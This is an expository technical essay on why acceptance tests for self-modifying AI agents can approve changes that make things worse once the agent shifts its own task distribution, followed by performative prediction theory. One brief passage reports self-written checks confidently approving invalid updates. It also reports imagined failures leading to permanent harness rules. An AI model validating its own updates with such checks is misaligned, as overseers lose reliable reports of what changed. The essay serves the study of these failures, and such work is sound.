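# How a self-modifying agent's changes can invalidate the tests that approved them

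## Why a modified agent is not tested on the tasks it will meet

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change the parts of itself that determine how it works. Today it usually consists of a large language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and control logic that turn the model into an agent. Some of these agents rewrite only their harness, while others also train the model's weights on records of their own work. Much of the research concerns coding agents, since a computer can run a program and check the result. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 methods for building such agents and finds that 99 use execution outcomes, such as passed or failed tests, to make or choose their updates.

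Most of these systems repeat the same cycle. The incumbent, which is the agent now in use, works through tasks and fails at some of them. From the failures the incumbent, or another model working on its behalf, writes a modification: a new line in the prompt, an extra tool, a different rule for when to stop. The incumbent with that modification applied is the candidate. An acceptance test, meaning a rule that decides from measured scores, then either puts the candidate in the incumbent's place or throws it away. Zhou and colleagues write this last step as

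$$A_{t+1} = \tilde{A}_{t+1} \ \text{ if the candidate passes}, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $A_t$ is the agent in use at round $t$ and $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$ is the candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, works in roughly this way, although it keeps an archive of variants instead of a single incumbent.

The rules for accepting an edit vary in strictness, but their scores all come from tasks collected before the modified agent goes into service. Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent edits prompts, memory files and control code, keeps an edit only if accuracy on a validation set goes up, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026). *Veritas* (2026), which applies the loop to a harness for generating verifiers (programs that check an agent's work), describes a stricter rule. The mean change over several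 benchmarks had to be positive, no benchmark could get worse, and a set of regression checks had to pass. For the last seven of its 32 rounds, a different rule, fixed in advance, judged each benchmark separately. It required a p-value below 0.05, pooled over two runs, and an improvement in the second run. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that also requires the user's approval and can roll back an update.

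### The assumption behind the test

An agent's score on a sample of tasks predicts its score on other tasks only if the sample resembles them. Cai and colleagues make explicit the usual assumption that the tasks users send follow a fixed distribution, $D_{user}$. Let $V(A,t)$ be the score that agent $A$ can expect on task $t$. They compare agents by the average of $V$ over $D_{user}$ and count an adoption as reliable when the candidate's average exceeds the incumbent's over the same $D_{user}$. They prove that if $D_{user}$ stays fixed through a sequence of adoptions, then with high probability the last agent beats the first by at least the sum of the margins that the acceptance test guaranteed along the way.

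Older theory makes the same assumption. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) reviews results that might apply to such agents, including bounds on forgetting in continual learning and guarantees of safe policy improvement. Sengupta finds that each result assumes the task stream, the evaluator or the environment is fixed independently of the learner, but a self-evolving agent produces some of these itself.

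The tasks a deployed agent meets can depend on the agent itself. An agent's induced distribution is the distribution of tasks, states or data that arises when that agent is deployed. A self-induced shift is a change in this distribution that the agent causes by modifying itself. The idea predates today's language-model agents. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, had already described the effect without using that name.

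Krueger and colleagues worried mainly about incentives. A system that predicts what people will click can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by changing its audience until the audience is easier to predict. They wrote small "unit tests" to find out which learning algorithms drift towards the second method. An acceptance test can go wrong even if the agent has no tendency to seek out easy work, as long as the agent affects which work arrives. This shift is not always harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision-warning system for drivers, which, if it works, prevents the crashes it predicted and so changes its own data as its designers hoped.

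### How a modification changes the tasks

An agent that works in many steps partly determines what it sees next, because its policy, the rule (usually probabilistic) by which it chooses each action, leads it into some situations and away from others. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of driving, where a lane change alters the paths of nearby cars, so a new rule for changing lanes creates different traffic situations. Similarly, if a modification makes a coding agent run the whole test suite before it reads any code, the agent will have a long error log in front of it at a point where the incumbent had a source file. An acceptance test's score reflects these new situations if the candidate runs each task live, but not if the test reuses stored records of the incumbent. Even a live test usually starts every task from a clean copy, whereas a deployed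 agent may return to a repository or memory file that its own earlier work has altered.

Some of an agent's output also comes back to it as data. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes a method in which a coding agent plants bugs in software and then learns to repair them, so its training cases change with its abilities. When a system trains on its own output, rare cases can disappear from the data and variety can shrink unless real data stays in the mix, a known danger that Sengupta summarises. Test data can also become outdated as the agent changes. Cai and colleagues propose a test that weighs gains on tasks the incumbent fails against changes on tasks it solves. Which tasks fall into each group depends on the incumbent, so their scheme collects a new sample after every adoption, even if users keep sending the same work.

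Ordinary medical records can conceal such feedback. Caruana and others reported in 2015 that patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of pneumonia. According to Krueger and colleagues, this was because these patients had already received more aggressive care. The prediction fitted the old records well, but a hospital that acted on it by treating these patients less aggressively would have removed the cause of their good outcomes and made later outcomes worse.

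Finally, people and other agents react to the modified agent. In the recommender example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones. The readers who stay may also change their minds about what interests them. Statisticians call the first effect covariate shift, because the mix of inputs changes (here, who is reading), and the second concept shift, because the right answer for a given input changes (what a given reader will click on). Someone who finds that a coding agent handles small fixes well may start to send it larger jobs. In a game, the opponents change how they play. A test on a fixed set of tasks cannot measure these reactions because they begin only when the candidate is in use, which is why Cai and colleagues call the candidate's task distribution "counterfactual before adoption".

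### Three measures of gain

If the tasks depend on the agent, "the candidate is better" can mean several things. Let $I$ be the incumbent, $C$ the candidate, and $D_I$ and $D_C$ their induced distributions. Let $S(A, D)$ be the average score of agent $A$ on tasks from distribution $D$. Then

$$\text{old-task gain} = S(C, D_I) - S(I, D_I)$$

$$\text{new-task gain} = S(C, D_C) - S(I, D_C)$$

$$\text{before-and-after change} = S(C, D_C) - S(I, D_I)$$

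An acceptance test normally estimates the old-task gain by running both agents on the work that the incumbent attracts. The new-task gain compares them on the work that the candidate attracts, so it helps determine whether the candidate is the better agent for the work that comes in after the replacement. If nothing else changes in the meantime, an operator sees the before-and-after change on a chart of average scores.

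Two of these quantities have counterparts in recent papers. Cai and colleagues define one measure of improvement that compares both agents on the incumbent's tasks and another that compares them with each on its own tasks. Wang and colleagues make nearly the same division for agents in simulated worlds. Their "direct" improvement holds the incumbent's world fixed, and their "actor" improvement lets the environment respond to the candidate. A third level, "strategic" improvement, also lets other agents adapt. The new-task gain requires scoring the incumbent in the candidate's world, and none of the three levels includes that score.

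The measures are tied together by simple algebra. Adding and subtracting $S(C, D_I)$ gives

$$\text{before-and-after change} = \text{old-task gain} + \big[S(C, D_C) - S(C, D_I)\big].$$

The bracket compares one agent, the candidate, on two distributions, $D_C$ and $D_I$. Cai and colleagues prove that if scores run from 0 to 1, the absolute value of the bracket is at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Their proof also contains a tighter bound, which is this distance multiplied by the gap between the candidate's best and worst expected scores on any task. A change in the mix of tasks therefore doesn't affect the expected score of an agent that does equally well on all of them.

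### An example with easy and hard tasks

Suppose that 80% of the tasks sent to an agent are easy and 20% are hard. The current agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, for an average of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. Two possible replacements, A and B, both do better on easy tasks. Users who notice this start sending more hard tasks, until 60% of the tasks are hard.

| | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
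|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Hard tasks solved | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Average with 20% hard | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Average with 60% hard | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Old-task gain | | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| New-task gain | | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Before-and-after change | | −0.10 | −0.28 |

Candidate A is better than the incumbent on every kind of task. It passes the test and goes into service, but the average score drops from 0.78 to 0.68 because more of the tasks are now hard. An engineer who saw only the average score would probably roll A back. That would be a mistake if the harder tasks kept coming, because the incumbent would score only 0.54 on the new mix. The averages don't show whether users are better off than before A arrived. Out of 100 tasks, the incumbent solved 72 easy ones and 6 hard ones, while A solves 38 easy ones and 30 hard ones. Users therefore get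 more out of A if a solved hard task is worth more than about 1.4 solved easy ones.

Candidate B also passes, by 0.80 to 0.78. With a share $h$ of hard tasks, its advantage over the incumbent is

$$0.05(1-h) - 0.10h = 0.05 - 0.15h,$$

which is positive below $h = 1/3$ and negative above it. The test ran at $h = 0.2$ and was right about that mix. At $h = 0.6$ the incumbent is the better agent. Testing on a thousand more tasks from the old mix would have confirmed the gain of 0.02 more precisely and left the mistake where it was.

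The old data did show B's weakness when the hard tasks were scored separately, though. A rule that no benchmark could get worse, like the earlier one in *Veritas*, would have rejected B if the hard tasks had been their own benchmark. This defence depends on guessing in advance which categories will matter and having enough tasks in each. One validation set in *Veritas* has 19 tasks, so a category with a fifth of them would have about four, too few to distinguish an agent that solves 30% from one that solves 20%.

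The example also simplifies the problem by assuming that only the mix of tasks changes. If the tasks within the "hard" group became harder too, the scores for each kind of task would no longer be valid, and the table could not be used to predict the new averages.

### Outside drift, overfitting and self-written tests

Several other problems can make an accepted modification disappoint, and they call for different remedies.

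Tasks can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used in snow. Most experiments on changing tasks for self-evolving agents are of this type, since the experimenters decide which tasks come next. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* trains an agent on questions about one database, then a second, then a third, in blocks of 50 tasks, and the agent's behavior does not affect the order. *SEABench* (2026) likewise lets a personal agent modify itself over a run of tasks, then freezes it and gives it safety tests to find updates that looked useful at first but go wrong in a later context. Such studies can show that an update fails to transfer to later tasks, but they do not show an update causing the change in tasks that makes it fail.

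In practice, outside drift and self-induced shift occur together. Cai and colleagues bound the total change from one step to the next by the sum of the change due to the new agent and the change due to its surroundings. If no new agent is adopted, only the change due to the surroundings remains. An operator who keeps the old agent running on a share of the traffic can therefore estimate the outside drift, as long as the users in that share do not react to what they hear about the new agent.

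Overfitting makes an agent's measured gain on old tasks larger than its true gain. After hundreds of candidates have competed on the same test set, the winner owes part of its score to peculiarities of those tasks. The remedy is to report results on tasks not used for selection. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) choose among versions of a coding agent using 48 problems from HumanEval+, a collection of short programming exercises, and report the winner's score on 100 others. Those 100 would expose an agent that had only learned the 48, but because they come from the same collection, they would not show how the agent performs if users move on to repairs in large repositories. Unlimited fresh test data from the old distribution would eliminate overfitting but not self-induced shift.

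A separate problem is that tests an agent writes for itself are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which self-written checks confidently approved invalid updates, and another study in which failures that had never happened led to permanent new rules in the harness in 15 of 60 runs. As a precaution, Sengupta's system admits a self-written test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, and keeps a separate grader that is never used to guide the search. Such precautions don't prevent self-induced shift. Wang and colleagues point out that even a fixed, external verifier that nobody has gamed can select the wrong update if deployment changes the environment in which the update has to work.

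### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on acceptance tests can be put in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A passed test licenses a change only for the distribution of tasks in the test.
2. Adopting the change moves that distribution.
3. Therefore a series of passed tests need not be a series of improvements.

In the example of easy and hard tasks, an agent can pass every test and still end up where it started. The incumbent attracts 20% hard tasks. B passes the test and replaces it, and the share of hard tasks rises to 60%. A careful operator now collects a new test set from current work. The old incumbent scores 0.54 on it against B's 0.50, so it passes if somebody proposes it as a modification of B. If users then return to their old habits, the share of hard tasks falls back to 20% and B passes again. In each cycle the two tests show gains of 0.02 and 0.04, but the agent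 returns to its original version. Half of the versions in use are B, which gives users an average score of 0.50 on the tasks they bring, compared with 0.78 for the original incumbent. Keeping the original test set would have prevented the cycle, since the old incumbent loses to B on it, but B would then have stayed in place permanently.

The first premise is more secure than the second. It is close to a point of logic about samples, but it has an exception that matters in practice. A candidate that is at least as good on every task, and better on some that it will meet, has a positive new-task gain whatever the mix of tasks. Candidate A is an example. The second premise is an empirical claim and will often be false or nearly so. For instance, an agent that converts invoices in a fixed format probably has little influence on which invoices arrive. The argument also shows only that improvement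 may fail. As Sengupta notes, a theorem whose assumptions are broken no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion can still be true, so the agent may well still be improving.

Whether the test result still holds depends on how far the task distribution moves compared with the margin by which the candidate passed. Cai and colleagues suggest increasing the margin the test requires by a bound on the distribution's response. In the example, A passed by 0.08, and its average stays above the incumbent's original 0.78 until the share of hard tasks reaches about 38%. B passed by 0.02 and falls below 0.78 at about 23%, a rise of less than three percentage points. However, the bound is needed before adoption, and the tasks that would reveal it arrive only afterwards.

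## Performative prediction: theory of models that change their own data

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose predictions change the data they predict. Its central quantity is sensitivity, which is how far the resulting data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. If operators can bound the sensitivity, they can work out how wrong a candidate model's score on old data might be before they adopt the model.

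*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework with the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, while a forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

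The theory was built for models with numerical parameters, and some of it has no obvious counterpart for an agent that rewrites its own prompt. But it answers the same question of how well a candidate's score on the incumbent's data predicts its performance once it is in use.

### The distribution map and sensitivity

Let $\theta$ be the list of numbers that specifies a model, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that arises when that model is in use. The function that takes each $\theta$ to its $D(\theta)$ is the distribution map. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss (its error, so lower is better) on a data point $z$, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself induces:

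$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In this formula, the parameter $\theta$ appears in both the loss and the distribution. An acceptance test on old data measures the candidate's loss on the distribution that the incumbent produced.

To measure how far the data move, Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$, also called the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, counting the amount of sand times how far it travels. Shifting every outcome by 0.3 costs 0.3, and so does shifting a tenth of the outcomes by 3. Total variation distance, by contrast, ignores how far the sand travels, so it can reach its maximum of 1 even when every outcome moves by a tiny amount. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

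$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it induces. Retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on its own induced distribution. In symbols,

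$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so the coin leans towards whatever the model predicts. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). A stable model has to predict the true probability, which requires $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, so $\theta_{PS} = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. The performative risk works out as

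$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta_{PO} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

When $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = +1$, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right, and has a risk of 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true chance once it is deployed is 77%. Its risk is still lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are. If the stable model were the incumbent, an acceptance test on its data would reject the optimal model, whose loss on those data is 0.1944. Tests on old data can therefore reject real improvements as well as approve false ones.

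### When repeated retraining settles down

Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining on the newest batch. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version, in which each new model is the best possible one for the data that the last model induced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

No candidate does better than this one on the incumbent's data, so it passes any test that requires only a positive gain on the old task, unless the incumbent was already just as good.

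The main theorem has three conditions. The loss must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, so that as a function of $\theta$ it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$. It must also be $\beta$-smooth, so that its gradient (its slope with respect to the parameters) changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ must be less than $\gamma/\beta$. If all three hold, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

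The proof compares two deployed models a distance $d$ apart. Their induced distributions are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so at any given $\theta$ the average gradients differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss is strongly convex, this difference can move its lowest point by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. After one round of retraining, the two models are thus at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\,d$ apart. If this factor is one half, ten rounds shrink any distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

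Above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Each new model has a squared error of 0 on the data it was trained on but an error of 1 once deployed, while a constant prediction of one half would have an error of 0.25. Outcomes can also jump at a cutoff in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

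If the loss has too little curvature, retraining may never settle, even when the data barely respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give a linear loss for which retraining keeps flipping the model's parameter between 1 and −1 at any positive sensitivity. This greatly restricts the theorem, since the loss of a large neural network isn't even convex in its weights.

The threshold describes the worst case, however. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues ran a credit-scoring simulation with a sensitivity parameter of 100, roughly ten thousand times the threshold $\gamma/\beta$, which was about 0.01. Their training method still approached a stable model, and did so faster when it collected more data between deployments.

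### A passed test that makes the error worse

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also use a simpler problem that works well as an acceptance test. A model predicts the mean of some quantity, and its prediction changes that mean. Suppose the true mean is $1 + s\theta$, where $\theta$ is the deployed prediction and $s$ is the sensitivity. The excess squared error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean. It excludes the random scatter that no prediction could remove.

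The incumbent predicts 0. The true mean is 1, so the excess error is 1. A candidate that predicts 1 has an excess error of 0 on the same data, and every reasonable test would accept it. But once the candidate is in use, the mean moves to $1 + s$ and its excess error becomes $s^2$.

| | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's error on its own data | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate's error on the incumbent's data | 0 | 0 |
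| Candidate's error on its own data | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| Incumbent's error on the candidate's data | 2.25 | 4.84 |
| Old-task gain (reduction in error) | +1 | +1 |
| New-task gain | +2 | +3.40 |
| Before-and-after change | +0.75 | −0.44 |

With $s = 0.5$, the change reduces the error, but by less than the test indicated. With $s = 1.2$, the approved change raises the error from 1 to 1.44. The old-task gain is the same in both columns, so more data from the incumbent would not distinguish the two cases. The errors after deployment depend on $s^2$, so they are the same for a negative $s$ of the same size, as with traffic forecasts that send drivers to another road.

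The difference grows with repeated retraining. With $s = 0.5$, the errors over successive rounds are 1, 0.25, 0.06 and so on, and the prediction settles at 2. With $s = 1.2$, they are 1, 1.44, 2.07 and 2.99, and the prediction diverges. Squared error has $\gamma/\beta = 1$ here, so the theorem's threshold lies between these two values of $s$. In both cases, every round passes its test because the error appears to fall to zero.

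The new-task gain is positive even in the bad case, because the incumbent would do far worse than the candidate on the data that the candidate induces. That comparison is misleading here because the map depends only on the model now in use. If the operator restores the old prediction, the mean and the error both return to 1. Rolling back therefore works, and the before-and-after change is the right measure. With the agent whose users had started to send harder tasks, by contrast, rolling back was a mistake as long as the hard tasks kept coming.

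### How much allowance a test needs

The error of an old-data test can be bounded in advance for a large class of losses. A loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the data if moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$. Turning the incumbent's distribution into the candidate's takes $W_1$ units of work, and each unit changes the average loss by at most $L$. Write $\theta_I$ for the incumbent and $\theta_C$ for the candidate. Then

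$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_C)}\ell(z;\theta_C) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_I)}\ell(z;\theta_C)\,\Big| \;\le\; L\,W_1\big(D(\theta_C), D(\theta_I)\big) \;\le\; L\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta_C - \theta_I\|.$$

The test's error is at most the Lipschitz constant times the sensitivity times the size of the change. Only the candidate's score needs this correction, since the incumbent is already scored on its own data. If the measured fall in loss exceeds $L\varepsilon\|\theta_C-\theta_I\|$ plus a margin for sampling error, the candidate has a lower performative risk than the incumbent. A guarantee about the new-task gain would need up to twice the correction, because the incumbent's score also changes in that comparison.

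The mean-prediction problem shows that the bound can be exact. If we use absolute instead of squared error, so that $L = 1$, and outcomes always equal the mean, the candidate's error on old data is 0 and the allowance is $s$. The measured gain is 1, which exceeds the allowance when $s = 0.5$, so the test accepts the candidate, but falls short when $s = 1.2$, so the test rejects it. The candidate's real error after deployment would equal the allowance in both cases.

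Usually the bound is looser. Squared error gets steeper further from the target, so it has a Lipschitz constant only over a limited range. For outcomes between 1 and $1+s$, the constant is $2s$, and the allowance of $2s^2$ is double the true error. At $s = 0.8$, the test would reject a change that cuts the error from 1 to 0.64. Smaller steps don't always help. With absolute error, moving the prediction by a small amount $d$ reduces the error on the old data by $d$ but requires an allowance of $sd$, so if $s$ is above 1, the test rejects steps of every size.

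Cai and colleagues propose the same kind of allowance, raising an agent's required margin by a bound on the distribution's response. These quantities are hard to define for agents. Prompts, unlike weights, have no definite distance between them. A pass-or-fail score on coding tasks has no obvious Lipschitz constant, because a small change to a task can turn a pass into a failure. The sensitivity also describes how the distribution responds to deployments that nobody has made yet.

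### Why a stable model need not be a better one

Stability is attractive partly because it is easy to check. An operator collects data under the current model, retrains, and checks whether the new model does better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never contradict it. Optimality is much harder to establish because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

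Stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for a $\gamma$-strongly convex, $L$-Lipschitz loss, every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. The two can even coincide, as they do in a traffic example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, where drivers crowd onto any route with a short predicted travel time.

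When the response is stronger, retraining can lead to the worst possible model. In the coin example, let $\mu = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, a stronger response than the original example allows. The coin is then fair except for the influence of the prediction, and the performative risk is $0.25 - 0.6\,\theta^2$. The conditions of the retraining theorem still hold, because $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and the sensitivity is 0.8. If the incumbent predicts heads 90% of the time when $X = +1$, heads come up 82% of the time, for a risk of 0.154. Retraining corrects the forecast to 82%, which lowers the loss on the old data to 0.148. But a less confident forecast influences the coin less, so heads now come up 75.6% of the time and the risk rises to 0.189. The next correction raises it to 0.211. Each retraining picks the best model for the data at hand, yet the sequence converges, as the theorem guarantees,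 to a forecast of 50%. That forecast is stable and matches the true probability, but its risk of 0.25 is the highest possible in this problem.

Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work that constructed cases in which stable models maximise the performative risk. They regard it as an open question which conditions on the distribution map would make stable models optimal.

A low performative risk isn't always desirable either. The optimal forecast for this coin, 100% heads, has a low risk of 0.10 because it makes the coin as lopsided as a forecast can. A recommender could lower its risk in the same way by making its audience's tastes more uniform, and Krueger and colleagues worried about this incentive. Whether a modification has helped users depends on whether the loss measures something they care about.

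### Environments with memory

The basic distribution map has no memory, so a given model always induces the same data whatever came before it. People do have memories. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music service, whose listeners' behaviour depends on the whole history of its recommendations. They quote a rule that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed for such cases:

$$D_t = (1-\alpha)\,D_{t-1} + \alpha\,D(\theta_t).$$

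In each period a share $\alpha$ of the distribution adjusts to the current model and the rest stays as it was.

This affects how long a live trial has to last. In the mean-prediction problem with $s = 1.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, 90% of outcomes in the first period after adoption still average 1, as the candidate predicts, and 10% average 2.2. The candidate's excess error is $0.1 \times 1.44 = 0.144$, far below the incumbent's 1. It climbs towards 1.44 as more of the data adjust, but passes 1 only in the twelfth period, so anyone running a ten-period trial would confidently recommend keeping the change.

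Memory also makes mistakes slower to undo. Suppose the data have fully adjusted to the candidate and the operator then goes back to predicting 0. The error jumps from 1.44 to about 4.5, because 90% of the outcomes still average 2.2, and it doesn't fall below 1.44 until the 21st period. An operator who judged the rollback by its first few periods would reverse it, even though it is the right decision in the long run. With memory, an operator therefore needs both the new-task gain, which describes the periods just after a rollback, and the before-and-after change, which describes the eventual result.

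### Performative reinforcement learning

Modeling an agent that acts in many steps requires more than a distribution of data points. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines which states it visits, but the rules of the environment are fixed, so a given action in a given state always has the same chance of each result. In performative reinforcement learning, the rules and rewards can depend on the deployed policy. Let $V(\pi, M)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and let $M(\pi)$ be the environment that results from deploying $\pi$. A policy $\pi$ is stable if it has the highest expected reward of any policy in $M(\pi)$, and optimal if it maximizes $V(\pi, M(\pi))$.

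Even a live test of the candidate measures $V(\pi_C, M(\pi_I))$ if it takes place in an environment the incumbent shaped. For example, such a test of a new lane-changing rule for self-driving cars doesn't capture how other drivers adapt after some weeks of meeting cars that use it, by learning to leave larger gaps or to close them.

Repeated retraining can also flip back and forth in this setting, as it did under the linear loss, because the expected reward has no curvature. It is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty to losses that lack curvature, and the same penalty works on the action frequencies if the environment responds weakly enough. The resulting policy is stable for the penalised objective, which differs from the reward the operator wanted.

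Performative prediction can be seen as a reinforcement-learning problem in which each action is the deployment of a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, without memory, it is closer to a bandit problem, where a learner tries options one by one and observes the reward from each. Such a learner could aim directly for the optimal model, but it would have to deploy some bad ones to find out how the data change in response.

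### What no-regret learning guarantees

A 2026 result by Farina and Perdomo removes nearly all the conditions on the distribution map. It concerns algorithms that choose a model, see some data, and update in each of $T$ rounds. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Examples are gradient descent on convex losses and retraining on all past data when the loss is strongly convex.

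Farina and Perdomo show that the models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ produced by any deterministic no-regret algorithm satisfy, in expectation and for a bounded loss,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta') \;+\; \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The theorem allows a distribution map of any sensitivity, even one with jumps. The uniform mixture is stable, meaning a system that picks one of the $T$ models at random for each prediction. The theorem does not imply that any single model, including the last, is stable. For some problems no stable single model exists, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-hard above the retraining threshold, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. The comparison on the right-hand side also uses the data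 that the mixture induced, so it does not measure how a rival model would do on the data that it would induce itself.

Retraining on all past data can reduce the error. In the example where the outcome jumps at one half, retraining on only the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1, with an error of 1. With all past data, the predictions settle close to one half and the average error approaches the optimal 0.25.

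A model can also be stable, with regret per round going to zero, and still have the largest possible error. This happens in the mean-prediction problem with $s = 1.2$ when predictions are restricted to between 0 and 10. Starting from 0, retraining on all past data gradually raises the prediction until it reaches 10 and stays there. The true mean is then 13, and the model is stable because 10 is the nearest allowed prediction. The excess squared error has risen from 1 to 9, the highest value for any allowed prediction.

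Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to environments with memory, again without assumptions about how the data respond. They score the rival models on the data that the actual history produced. But an operator who wants to know whether the first model should have stayed in place would need data from a history in which it did.

### Performative Risk Control

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Lipschitz allowance into a working acceptance rule. The method adjusts a single threshold $\lambda$, which controls how cautiously the system uses a model's predictions, and leaves the model itself unchanged. It aims to make the system less cautious without letting the risk exceed a limit $\alpha$.

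The procedure starts from a setting so cautious that the loss is zero. In each round it collects $n$ data points under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and looks for the lowest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\text{average loss of } \lambda \text{ on these data} \;+\; \text{confidence width} \;+\; \tau(\lambda_{t-1} - \lambda) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The confidence width accounts for sampling error, and the last term, which grows with the size of the step, accounts for the response of the data. The procedure deploys the new threshold, collects new data and repeats until the next step would be too small to matter.

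With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that the procedure deploys has a true risk of at most $\alpha$ on the data it induces, and the last one has a risk of at least $\alpha - \Delta\alpha$, so the procedure doesn't end up needlessly cautious. The operator chooses $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $\Delta\alpha$, although a small $\Delta\alpha$ requires many data points. The guarantee holds because deployment can raise the risk by at most the sensitivity times the step, and the rule leaves a margin of $\tau$ times the step.

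The guarantee therefore requires $\tau$ to be at least as large as the sensitivity, here meaning how far the distribution of losses moves per unit of change in the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from domain knowledge. They also assume that the loss is continuous in the threshold and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, that a setting with zero loss exists, and that each round provides fresh independent data.

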